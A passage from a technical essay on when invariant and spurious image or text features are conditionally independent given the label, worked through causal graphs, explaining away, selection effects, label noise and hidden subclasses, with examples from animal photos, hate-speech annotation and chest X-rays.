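The second premise is not always right about the direction. As *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) observes, a car causes its own shadow, but a road causes the presence of cars. Fortunately, the premise asks for more than the argument needs. If the road leads to the car and the car to its appearance in the picture, the graph is the reversed chain, and the independence still holds. It also holds if a third variable links class and context. Climate, for instance, affects both which animals live in a place and what grows there:

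background ← climate → species → shape

Knowing the species blocks this path, provided that climate does not also affect the shape of animals within a species.

That proviso belongs to the third premise, the weakest of the three. The maker of an artificial dataset can guarantee this premise by drawing the background at random within each class. In ordinary photographs, breed, region and season can link an animal's appearance to its surroundings. Wang and Veitch also warn that the invariant part of an image may affect the rest, so the two need not be independent. For example, a large animal close to the camera hides more of the grass.

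### Labels that come after the picture

One objection to the whole argument is that the image causes the label, because people annotate images by looking at the pixels. A fictional student raises this objection to the anticausal view of image classification in the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. Under the test in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, the image causes the annotation if editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. An outline that a doctor draws on a scan meets this test, but a pathology lab result does not. The label of a cow photograph also meets it, since an annotator would have written "camel" if someone had replaced the cow with a camel.

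Taken literally, the objection rules out all three graphs. In each, the label causes at least one feature, but an annotation cannot affect a photograph that already exists. Colored MNIST is an exception only because its makers added the colour after assigning the label.

The usual reply is that the label stands for the object in front of the camera. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) makes this reply for pictures of cows and camels. It distinguishes the labeling process, in which the picture causes a person to choose a label, from the process that produced the picture, in which the animal causes the pixels.

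The reply works if the annotation always matches the animal, because conditioning on either variable then selects the same pictures. Occasional mistakes make the features only slightly dependent within a class, as in the earlier example with 1% of labels wrong. The reply can fail if annotators use the background to decide on the label, because the label is then a common effect of the features. For a label such as a biopsy result, the reply is unnecessary because nobody uses the X-ray to determine the result.

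### From the assumption back to the graph

So far the argument has run from a graph to the independence. Proposition D.2 of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* runs the other way and asks which graphs remain possible if the independence holds alongside some other conditions. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that:

- neither the features nor the label affect the environment;
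- the invariant features are informative about the label within an environment;
- X_inv ⟂ X_sp | (Y, E);
- the invariant features are stable, so Y ⟂ E | X_inv;
- the spurious features are unstable, so Y and E are dependent given X_sp;
- the spurious features contain information about the label that the invariant ones lack.

Under these conditions, the spurious features must be effects of the label. The invariant features can be causes of the label, effects of the label that are not also effects of the environment, or other causes of those effects. The camera angle could be an invariant feature of the last kind. It doesn't influence the species, but it affects the outline in the picture, so knowing the angle helps to interpret the outline.

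The reversed chain, X_sp → Y → X_inv, implies the independence but is missing from the result, because one of the result's conditions fails whenever the background causes the label. For the background to be unstable, the environment must influence the label by some route other than the background, or the proportion of labels for a given background would never change. If that route is a direct arrow into the label, the invariant features are not stable. If it runs through the invariant features, the label is a common effect of the background and the invariant features, which are then dependent within each class.

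The result also restricts the common-cause graph. When the shape is purely an effect of the label, it is stable only if the share of cows is the same in every environment. The country in the table above with three times as many cows breaks this condition.

The condition on hidden causes is also needed. In the climate example, the background is not an effect of the species. If climate is unobserved and the environment changes only the background, all six listed conditions can hold, yet the conclusion about spurious features is false. Because the proposition assumes the independence, it gives no reason to believe that the independence holds for a particular dataset.

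### The same assumption in recent theory

Recent work still builds the independence into its models. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, study how the step size used in training affects a network's reliance on spurious features. They give each example a class label y, which governs the core features x^c, and a "bias label" b, which governs the spurious features x^s. The probabilities factorise as

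μ(x^c, x^s, y, b) = μ(x^c | y) μ(x^s | b) μ(y, b)

Summing over the bias label gives

μ(x^c, x^s, y) = μ(x^c | y) Σ_b μ(x^s | b) μ(y, b) = μ(x^c | y) μ(x^s | y) μ(y)

and dividing by μ(y) gives x^c ⟂ x^s | y. The middle step uses the fact that, in this model, the spurious features depend on the class only through the bias label.

The factor μ(y, b) does not specify why the two labels are related. The class may cause the bias label, the bias label may cause the class, or something else may cause both, so the model covers all three graphs from the start of this section as well as the climate example. In training, the two labels agree much more often than they would by chance, but in testing they are independent.

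Double MNIST, one of the datasets that Barsbey and colleagues built, shows two digits side by side. The left digit determines the class, and the brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of the training images. If the makers of such a dataset choose the two digits first and then choose an image of each separately, the factorisation is true by construction, and a crooked 7 on the left is no more likely than a neat one to have a crooked 7 beside it. Barsbey and colleagues also train networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the core feature is the person's gender and the spurious feature is hair colour. Nobody chose those two features separately, so the factorisation there is an assumption about how the photographs came about.

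## When the label is a common effect

The label can also be a common effect of the two features, as in X_inv → Y ← X_sp. The joint probability then contains the factor P(y | x_inv, x_sp), which generally cannot be written as a product of a function of x_inv and a function of x_sp.

### Two coins and a rule

Let X_inv and X_sp be two fair coins, tossed separately, each showing 0 or 1. Under the OR rule, the label is 1 if at least one coin shows 1. Under the XOR rule, it is 1 if the coins differ.

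| X_inv | X_sp | Probability | Label under OR | Label under XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Under OR, three equally likely rows have the label 1, and X_inv is 1 in two of them, so P(X_inv = 1 | Y = 1) = 2/3. If you also learn that X_sp = 1, two rows remain and the probability is 1/2. If you learn instead that X_sp = 0, one row remains and the probability is 1. Because these probabilities differ, X_inv and X_sp are not independent given Y = 1.

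This is explaining away. A label of 1 requires at least one coin to be 1, so seeing it raises the probability that X_inv = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. If X_sp is also seen to be 1, it fully accounts for the label, and the probability that X_inv = 1 falls back to 1/2. If X_sp is 0, X_inv must be 1. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) applies the term to the case where the other cause is present, and *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* calls the case where it is absent "augmentation".

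The causes need not be equally common, or always produce the effect. In *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) consider a party with 100 guests. Half of them ate tainted sandwiches, and 10% of each half arrived with flu. If the sandwiches and flu each always cause a fever, and nothing else does, then among the feverish guests, 10% of those who ate the sandwiches have flu, compared with 100% of those who did not. If 20% of the guests with neither cause also develop a fever, the 100% figure drops to 36%, still far above 10%.

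People reason this way without training when the causes are familiar. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house because of either a cold or a cat allergy. Most said that paw prints on the furniture should make Harry think a cold is less likely. They also said that a small dog barking next door should make a cold seem more likely again, because the dog could have left the prints.

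The XOR rule is the two-coin example from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. Neither coin alone predicts the label, but within a class, each coin determines the other. The conditional mutual information is one bit, compared with 0.19 bits under OR, so XOR violates the assumption as much as two coins can. Even so, comparing one feature at a time with the label would reveal no spurious correlations.

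### Whether a common effect must break the independence

An open path in a causal graph permits dependence but does not guarantee it. So a label could in principle have both features as causes and still leave them independent within each class. If the features are independent overall, Bayes' rule gives

P(x_inv, x_sp | Y=1) = P(x_inv) P(x_sp) P(Y=1 | x_inv, x_sp) / P(Y=1)

The right-hand side splits into a part for the shape and a part for the background exactly when

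P(Y=1 | x_inv, x_sp) = a(x_inv) b(x_sp)

for some functions a and b. When this holds, the features remain independent in class 1 even though both affect the label.

For two yes-or-no features, Henrion and Druzdzel reduce the condition to a comparison of two products. Write p₁₁ for the probability of label 1 when both features are present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ when only one is, and p₀₀ when neither is. The features are independent in class 1 if p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁. If the left side is smaller, each feature makes the other less likely, as under OR. If it is larger, each makes the other more likely. They illustrate this last case with a fire that needs both fuel and a spark. Once you have seen smoke, finding flammable material makes an ignition source more likely.

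The next table applies this to 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of cow outline (clear or vague) and background (grass or sand). It shows how many of each 100 receive the label "cow" under two arrangements. In the first, an annotator writes "cow" only if the picture passes two separate checks, one on the outline and one on the background. Clear outlines pass the outline check 90% of the time and vague ones 30% of the time. Grass always passes the background check, and sand passes it a third of the time. In the second arrangement, half the annotators judge only by the outline and the other half only by the background. The first group writes "cow" for 90% of clear outlines and 10% of vague ones, and the second for 90% of grass pictures and 10% of sand pictures.

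| Picture | Two checks | Two kinds of annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Clear outline, grass | 90 | 90 |
| Clear outline, sand | 30 | 50 |
| Vague outline, grass | 30 | 50 |
| Vague outline, sand | 10 | 10 |

With two checks, the probabilities have the product form. Outline and grass are independent among the pictures labelled "cow", where 75% of those with a clear outline show grass, and so do 75% of those with a vague one. They are dependent among the other pictures, where grass appears in 13% of those with a clear outline and 44% of those with a vague one.

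With two kinds of annotator, the assumption fails for both labels. The shares on grass are 64% and 83% among the pictures labelled "cow", and 17% and 36% among the rest. Labels from either kind of annotator alone would satisfy the assumption, because only one feature would affect them. Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, points out that the simple product condition is not enough when the effect has other, unobserved causes, which here is who wrote the label.

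### A proof for two classes

With only two classes, the failure in the other class is unavoidable. Suppose the features are independent overall and within class 1, so that P(Y=1 | x_inv, x_sp) = a(x_inv) b(x_sp). The probability of class 0 is then 1 − a(x_inv) b(x_sp). For the features to be independent within class 0, this must also be a product, c(x_inv) d(x_sp).

Take any two shapes, x and x′, and any two backgrounds, z and z′. Then

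[1 − a(x)b(z)] [1 − a(x′)b(z′)] = [1 − a(x)b(z′)] [1 − a(x′)b(z)]

because both sides equal c(x) c(x′) d(z) d(z′). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

[a(x) − a(x′)] [b(z) − b(z′)] = 0

So either a has the same value for every shape, in which case the shape does not affect the label, or b has the same value for every background, in which case the background does not affect it. Therefore, if both features affect a two-valued label, they are dependent within at least one class. The proof doesn't require faithfulness, and the features can have any number of values.

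Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions*, reached the same conclusion for yes-or-no features using the "noisy-OR" model, in which each cause that is present has a separate chance of producing the effect. The effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it, so the probability of its absence is the product of the causes' probabilities of failing, and the causes remain independent when the effect is absent. For example, if you find paw prints in a house, evidence that a Persian cat lives there makes a tabby less likely, but if you find none, both cats become less likely and learning about one tells you nothing about the other.

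The proof does need the features to be independent overall. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, study the model

log P(Y=1 | x_inv, x_sp) = δ₀ + δ₁x_inv + δ₂x_sp + δ₃x_inv x_sp

in which δ₃ = 0 gives the product form. They measure the dependence between the features by the odds ratio, which is 1 when two yes-or-no features are independent. Within class 1, it equals the overall odds ratio times e^δ₃, so an existing dependence can cancel the one that the label creates. In the earlier table with 400 cows and 400 camels, the overall odds ratio for humps and grass is 0.44 and the factor is 2.25, which gives exactly 1. Those pictures could therefore have come from a graph in which hump and background both cause the label and an extra arrow joins them. It would take an exact coincidence, which is what faithfulness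 rules out.

### Labels with more than two values

With more classes, the independence can hold in all of them. For example, a wildlife survey might label each picture with both the animal and the ground, as "cow on grass", "cow on sand", "camel on grass" or "camel on sand". Shape and background both cause this label, but if they are independent overall, they are also independent within each class. Among the pictures labelled "cow on grass", the look of the cow gives no information about the kind of grass.

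If a(x_inv) is the probability that the survey records a cow and b(x_sp) the probability that it records grass, the four classes have probabilities ab, a(1−b), (1−a)b and (1−a)(1−b). Each is a function of x_inv times a function of x_sp, and they add up to 1. With only two classes, if one has probability ab, the other has probability 1 − ab, which does not factor this way. Merging every class except "camel on sand" makes the label an OR again, and the dependence returns. However, a label that records the background is of little use for a classifier that is supposed to ignore the background.

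### A hidden cause of the label

Many people who would not draw an arrow from the background to the label would accept that some third variable U influences both. This can conceal a collider:

X_inv → Y ← U → X_sp

The background has no effect on the label, but the only path between the two features still has arrows meeting at Y. Knowing the label makes X_inv and U dependent, and X_sp carries information about U. Let U be the second coin in the OR example, and let X_sp be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. In class 1, X_sp is then 1 in 50% of cases when X_inv is 1 and in 90% when X_inv is 0. An exact copy would give 50% and 100%, so copying errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

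Now turn one arrow around:

X_inv ← Y ← U → X_sp

U still influences both the label and the background, but the graph is the same as in the earlier climate example, so the features are independent within each class.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each graph. In one, a program uses the text of a product review to predict how many readers will mark it as helpful. The text causes the votes. If books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are quicker to vote, then product type is a common cause of positive sentiment and votes. Among reviews with many votes, a careless one probably got them because it was for a book, so it is more likely to be positive than a careful one, which makes quality and sentiment dependent within the class.

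In the other example, a program predicts a film review's star rating from its text. The rating stands for the reviewer's opinion, which causes the text. Fans of romantic comedies may rate every film more highly than horror fans do, which links the rating to the genre. But once you know the rating, words that depend only on the reviewer's opinion give no further information about the genre.

Veitch and colleagues prove the corresponding results for predictors whose output would not change if only the sentiment or the genre were altered. The output must be independent of the sentiment overall in the first example, and of the genre within each rating in the second. These requirements generally conflict, so a training penalty designed for one graph can be wrong for the other.

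When a hidden cause links the label and the background, the assumption can therefore hold or fail depending on whether the shape causes the label or the label causes the shape. This direction makes no difference when the label causes the background.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that the invariant features cause the label, and they classify the spurious features of several common datasets by their relation to the label. In a dataset of satellite images labeled by land use, they call the region "confounded" because data for certain uses were easier to collect in some regions, which are therefore over-represented for those uses. In their graph, region and invariant features are independent overall but not within a class. But one could equally draw the arrow from land use to appearance,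 since an airport has runways because it is an airport. Region and invariant features would then be independent within each class, even with the same confounder.

### Annotators influenced by the context

A direct arrow from background to label is most plausible when people assign labels by looking at the image. In an experiment in *When Pigs Fly* (2021), people recognised objects, especially small ones, more accurately in a normal setting than with no setting. Their accuracy fell when the scene violated gravity or the object was surrounded by things it rarely appears with. A person labelling a small, blurred cow may therefore be more likely to get it right on grass than in a living room. *Notes on image annotation* (2012), which draws on one person's experience of labelling more than 250,000 objects, also raises the question of whether an object's identity comes from its own features or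 from its surroundings.

The design of the labelling task can add an arrow to the causal graph even if every annotator has perfect eyesight. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the annotators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, saw one proposed label at a time and only confirmed whether it was valid for the picture, with instructions to ignore any other objects. A picture of a cow in front of a tractor could therefore receive the label "tractor". If a picture with that label has a cow as its main subject, there must be a tractor elsewhere in it, but if the main subject is a tractor, there need not be a second one. The label follows the OR rule again, with the main subject and its surroundings as the two coins.

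The best evidence that annotators respond to more than the content comes from research on offensive language. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who knew a tweet's probable dialect called it offensive significantly less often. The text was unchanged, so the difference arose in the annotation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that annotators who aren't told the dialect are more likely to label comments in African American English as abusive, and treats the extra labels as mistakes. If harsh content and dialect both make the label "offensive" more likely, then among tweets with that label, those in African American English will probably be milder on average than the rest.

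Annotators also differ from one another. In a 2022 experiment that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also reviews, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) adds that annotators judge the same data differently depending on what they know about the purpose of the labels. Pooled labels from such annotators resemble the second column of the cow table, where a mixture of people created dependence in both classes.

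Whether dialect is still a spurious feature in these datasets depends on the definition. Kaur and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it does not cause the label. Dialect does affect the recorded label, so it is not spurious by their definition. Chen and colleagues define spurious features as those that should not inform the label, and dialect is a clear example. Their definition fits the purpose better, because the goal is to identify offensive tweets, and dialect affects only the label the annotator records. But it makes testing awkward, because a model that has learned the annotators' bias will score well on test labels from the same annotators.

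### Words that change each other's meaning

In language, the second feature often legitimately affects the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses simple sentences such as "the pizza was great", in which the verb may be negated and the adjective may be favourable or unfavourable. Sentiment depends on both, by the XOR rule. Suppose 80% of the negative sentences have the form "was disappointing" and 20% have the form "wasn't great". Within that class, "wasn't" always precedes a favourable adjective and "was" always precedes an unfavourable one. If half the sentences in each class contain a negation, neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, as with the coins, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

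Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use this to separate two kinds of correlation that researchers had both called spurious. In their graph, the words of a text have a common cause, such as the writer, and any word may also affect the label. The title "Titanic" can correlate with positive reviews because a search engine returns positive reviews of famous films, but changing the title would not change the sentiment. The word "not" correlates with the label partly because it helps to determine it. Joshi and colleagues measure the difference with two probabilities:

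- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word replaced this one, in texts that have both the word and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

The word "Titanic" has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it.

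They then tested whether methods for removing spurious correlations affect the two kinds of feature differently. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which had the label "neutral". The necessary feature was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. In one experiment, they balanced the labels and trained a language model only on pairs with high overlap. It performed poorly on pairs with low overlap, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. The same experiment with "!!" showed no large difference. In another experiment, they erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, whereas erasing "!!" made little difference.

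Word overlap and exclamation marks differ in many ways besides necessity, so these results alone do not show that necessity is the reason. A test with artificial sequences of symbols is cleaner because both versions use the same spurious feature, the presence of the symbol 2. In the first version, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match, and the 2 is irrelevant. In the second, the label is the XOR of that match and the presence of a 2. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, its presence became harder to recover from the network's representation in the first version. In the second, where the network needed the 2 to compute the label, its presence remained easy to recover even when the correlation was zero.

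Joshi and colleagues say that the dependence between "not" and sentiment is not spurious in itself. But they define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes "not" highly spurious. They admit this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. For example, "great" would be partly spurious too, because "wasn't" can reverse it. Veitch and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst, who has to judge what the prediction is for.

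The definition by stability is more useful. The probability of a positive review given "not" changes with how often people write "not bad", so the word alone is unstable. The probability given both "not" and the adjective hardly changes from one collection of reviews to another, so the two words belong together in X_inv. The assumption should then be that this combination is independent of features like the film's title within each class.

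Researchers can still disagree about the graph for a single dataset. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the same inference task, Kaur and colleagues classify negation as an effect of the label, because the contradiction leads to the negation. Joshi and colleagues agree that crowd workers tended to negate a sentence when they had to contradict it, but say that negation also affects the label. Eisenstein notes that text can be an effect of the label if the writer had the label in mind, or its cause if an annotator read the text before labeling it.

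Even though the writer starts from the label, negation and the choice of verb are not independent given the label. Someone who has to contradict "the sum will grow" can write "the sum will not grow" or "the sum will shrink", but "the sum will not shrink" would not contradict it. The choice of verb therefore depends on whether the sentence contains "not".

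## Other routes to dependence within a class

Features can be dependent within a class even if neither causes the label, as with the verb and the negation in a contradiction. This happens when one feature affects the other, when something that varies within the class affects both, when the recorded label is sometimes wrong, or when both features influence which examples enter the dataset.

### An arrow between the features

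A camera with automatic exposure lets in less light when there is a white animal in front of it, so the grass behind a white cow comes out darker than the grass behind a black one. The graph is the usual common cause with one arrow added:

coat colour ← label → background brightness, plus coat colour → background brightness

Knowing the label blocks the path through the label but not a direct arrow between the features. The arrow can also run from the spurious feature to the invariant one, as when tall grass hides a cow's legs and changes its visible outline. The artificial dataset from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, mentioned earlier, has a direct arrow by design.

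A finer label doesn't really help here. If we split the class into "white cow" and "black cow", coat colour and background brightness become independent within each new class, but only because coat colour no longer varies there.

Knowing the exposure may help, depending on how the camera sets it. If the camera measures light only from the animal, the arrow is a chain, coat colour → exposure → background brightness, and knowing the exposure blocks it. But many cameras measure light from the whole scene, which makes exposure a common effect of the coat and the scenery. Conditioning on it then creates a new dependence. For example, if a white cow and a darker cow are photographed at the same exposure, the white cow was probably in a dimmer place.

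A safer choice of spurious feature is the actual brightness of the scenery, which we can work out using the exposure setting. A cow's coat does not change the scenery, so the direct arrow disappears. Whether such an arrow exists can therefore depend on how we define the background. For example, exposure can change the recorded brightness of grass, but not whether the background is grass.

### Subclasses

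Suppose the class "cow" consists of Highland cattle and a lowland breed in equal numbers. In 90% of the Highland pictures the animal has a visibly long coat, and 90% show moorland. For the lowland breed both figures are 10%. Within each breed, coat and background are independent. For 100 pictures of each breed, the expected numbers are:

| | Long coat, moorland | Long coat, elsewhere | Short coat, moorland | Short coat, elsewhere |
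|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highland | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Lowland | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All cows | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Among all the cows, 82% of the long-coated animals stand on moorland, but only 18% of the short-coated ones do. The breed is a common cause of the two features:

coat ← breed → background

The label "cow" does not specify the breed, so it leaves this path open. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes the general phenomenon, Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when we divide a population into subpopulations.

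The earlier formula for the overall dependence between features in a two-class problem also gives the size of this dependence, with breeds in place of classes. If q is the share of Highland cattle, then within the class "cow"

P(long coat, moorland) − P(long coat) P(moorland) = q (1 − q) × (difference in coat) × (difference in background)

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It would be zero if either difference were zero, so it doesn't matter how different the breeds look as long as they stand in the same places equally often.

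A label that records the breed restores the independence, but datasets often lack one. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) calls the resulting differences in performance "hidden stratification" and proposes GEORGE, a method that estimates the missing subclasses and then uses them in training. GEORGE relies on evidence that a network's internal representation often carries information about unlabelled subclasses. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) likewise found that a simple clustering method could produce groups with different proportions of the hidden subclasses. However, estimated subclasses are also mixtures, so some dependence may remain within each.

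The best-known real example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) found drains in 80% of the positive cases in one collection. Often these images showed no other sign of pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked, so within the positive class a drain is evidence that the lung has re-expanded.

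This can be a serious problem for a classifier that relies on drains. Patients without a drain are the clinically important group because they still need treatment. *No Subclass Left Behind* cites a well-known model that did substantially worse on these patients.

Splitting the class into treated and untreated cases lets us measure such failures. The split restores independence only trivially, because nearly every treated patient has a drain and no untreated patient does, so the spurious feature hardly varies within a subclass. The drain also lets the trapped air out, so there is a direct arrow from the spurious feature to the lung's appearance.

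Researchers were still studying this shortcut in 2026, partly because few X-ray collections record drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses manual drain annotations for 3,709 images with pneumothorax. A network trained on those annotations labels drains in the images without it. Estimates of how drains relate to a lung's appearance are therefore more reliable in the pneumothorax class.

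### Pooled environments

An environment can be a common cause of both features, just as a breed can. If the Highland pictures come from one country and the lowland pictures from another, the table stays the same, with country in place of breed. Shape and background are then independent given the label and the environment, but not given the label alone. If the environment affects only one of the features, they remain independent given the label when the environments are pooled.

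Kaur and colleagues derive a corresponding rule for training. If the invariant features correlate with the environment, then of the independence conditions they consider, only those that also condition on the environment remain valid. They tested this on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, after making the lighting correlate with the category. The toys differed between training environments. A penalty that pushed the model's output towards independence from the lighting, given the category and the environment, led to 85.4% accuracy in a new environment, compared with 79.7% when the penalty conditioned on the category alone. On coloured digits, where every environment draws from the same distribution of shapes, the two penalties led to 70.4% and 69.7%.

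Pooling the training environments can directly explain little of the gap on small NORB, which Kaur and colleagues attribute to the different toys. The correlation between lighting and category was 0.90 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other. If these figures are the shares of pictures with their category's usual lighting, and the environments are the same size, then within a category the lighting gives only about 0.007 bits of information about the environment. Pooling cannot create more dependence than that between toy and lighting. Comparing pictures within one environment may have helped for another reason, for example because the model no longer had to treat different toys alike.

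### When nobody recorded the environment

Conditioning on the environment requires a record of which environment each example came from. Group invariant learning is a family of methods for datasets without that record. These methods divide the training examples into groups using the spurious feature, sometimes together with the label, and look for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in every group. This works only if the invariant features also have the same relation to the label in every group.

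Chen and colleagues show that this is indeterminate if an unrecorded environment acts on both features and the label also affects the spurious one. By Bayes' rule, what a background adds to the prediction for a given shape depends on P(x_sp | y, x_inv), which they expand as

P(x_sp | y, x_inv) = Σ_e P(x_sp | y, e) P(e | y, x_inv)

If the invariant and spurious features were independent given the label, the left side would be P(x_sp | y). Here it also depends on how the environment affects each feature, which is unknown without further assumptions.

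For a group g defined by background and label, the relation between shape and label within the group is

P(y | x_inv, g) ∝ P(y | x_inv) P(g | y, x_inv)

If the features are independent given the label, the last factor is P(g | y). The relation within a group then differs from the overall one only because the group has a different mix of classes, and reweighting the examples to give all groups the same mix removes the difference. If the environment acts on both features, the last factor also depends on the shape, and reweighting the classes cannot correct for that.

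Take two countries with 1,000 pictures each. In both, 25% of humped animals and 75% of humpless ones are cows, so the relation between hump and label is stable. But 80% of the animals in the first country have humps, compared with 20% in the second. In the first country, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass, while in the second, half of each do. Someone pools the pictures without keeping track of which country each came from, then groups them by background.

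| | All pictures | Grass | Sand | Grass, reweighted | Sand, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(cow \| hump) | 25% | 60% | 7% | 36% | 13% |
| P(cow \| no hump) | 75% | 81% | 68% | 61% | 82% |

The last two columns give cows and camels equal weight within each group. The hump's relation to the label still differs between grass and sand, so a method that requires the same relation in every group would reject the hump even though it is a stable feature. If half the animals in each country had humps, the reweighted figures would be 25% and 75% in both groups.

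The correction can even do damage by creating a difference between the groups. Suppose instead that the background depends only on the country, and grass appears in 90% of all pictures from the first country and 10% of those from the second. Then P(cow | hump) is 25% in both groups before reweighting, but 35% on grass and 17% on sand afterwards. We cannot tell from the pooled pictures alone which correction is right. Chen and colleagues call the independence their most central assumption, and leave it to future work to find graphs that violate it but still allow group invariant learning to succeed.

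### Wrong labels

Now let the true class be the common cause of the two features, and let the recorded label be a separate effect of the true class:

shape ← true class → background, plus true class → recorded label

Knowing only the recorded label leaves the features dependent, as in the earlier example with 1% of the labels wrong. (In Colored MNIST the colour depends on the recorded label itself, so the independence survives the label errors there.)

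Suppose there are two equally common classes, 0 and 1, each feature matches the true class 90% of the time, and the recorded label is right 90% of the time. Among the examples labelled 1, 90% truly belong to class 1 and 10% to class 0, so

P(both features = 1 | label 1) = 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.73

Each feature alone equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so if the features were independent, both would equal 1 with probability 0.82² ≈ 0.67. The small gap between this and the actual probability has a large effect on individual predictions. The shape is 1 with probability 0.89 when the background is 1, but only 0.50 when the background is 0, because a background that doesn't fit the label suggests that the label is wrong.

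This is the Highland cattle example again, with correctly and wrongly labelled examples as the subclasses. The finer label that restores the independence is the true class, which experts may be able to supply for at least part of a dataset. If the errors do not depend on the features and their rate is known, a calculation is enough. Among the examples labelled 0, both features equal 1 with probability 0.09. Solving the two mixture equations gives

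P(both features = 1 | true class 1) = (0.9 × 0.73 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.8 = 0.81

which is 0.9², as independence requires.

Label errors in real datasets may depend on the features. In the X-ray collection with the chest drains, 90% of the pneumothorax labels were correct overall, but only 60% were correct on images without a drain. If drains appear in 80% of the images with that label, about 97% of the labels on images with drains must be correct. The calculation above assumes the same error rate with and without a drain, so it would be wrong for such data.

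The label errors also counteract the effect of treatment. Among the images labelled "pneumothorax", many of those with a drain show a re-expanded lung, while 40% of those without one show no pneumothorax. Drains and visibly collapsed lungs could therefore look nearly independent within the class, even though both treatment and label errors link them. Correcting only the labels might then make the dependence stronger.

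### Selection

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, says that selection bias causes all spurious correlations that arise from sampling, and gives careless web scraping as one source. But in a set of animal photographs, for example, selection can create a correlation between label and background without making shape and background dependent within a class.

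Let S = 1 mean that an example enters the dataset, and suppose that this depends only on the label and the background:

label → S ← background

An editor might prefer cows on grass and camels on sand, for example. Since the shape has no further influence on the choice,

P(x_inv | x_sp, y, S = 1) = P(x_inv | x_sp, y)

and if the features were independent given the label before the selection, the right side is P(x_inv | y). The independence therefore survives. To put it another way, if a quarter of the cows on sand have a visible hump and the editor discards half of those pictures without regard to the hump, a quarter of the remaining ones still have one. Kaur and colleagues obtain the same result from d-separation, and Chen and colleagues extend their theory to datasets in which this kind of selection differs between environments.

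Kaur and colleagues note that the shape's relation to the label stays the same under selection only if the invariant features fully predict the label, or if the label noise is independent of whatever drives the selection. For example, if the editor keeps every cow but only a third of the camels, the hump's relation to the label changes, as in the earlier country with three times as many cows. Hump and background still remain independent within each class.

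Selection on both features is different:

shape → S ← background

Every example in the dataset has S = 1, so we always condition on the collider, and conditioning on the label as well doesn't close the path. This is Berkson's paradox, named after the Mayo Clinic statistician and physician who identified it in the 1940s. *Taming Entanglement* also cites an earlier source, a 1921 work by the geneticist Sewall Wright. In the standard example, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repeats, two independent diseases can become negatively correlated among hospital patients. This is explaining away again, since either disease can put a person in hospital.

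Filtering photographs can create dependence without explaining away. Imagine 400 pictures of cows, 100 for each combination of white or brown coat and snow or bare earth. A program discards the pictures in which it cannot find an animal. It finds 80% of the white cows on earth and 80% of the brown cows on snow, but only 20% of the white cows on snow and 20% of the brown cows on earth. Coat and background were independent in the original set, but in the pictures that remain, 20% of the white cows stand on snow, compared with 80% of the brown ones.

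The dependence would not arise if the probability of keeping a picture had the product form described earlier for labels with two causes, as when separate checks reject blurred animals and ugly scenery. For labels, that form could not keep the features independent in both classes. Here, the discarded pictures are not part of the dataset, so the features only need to be independent among the pictures that remain.

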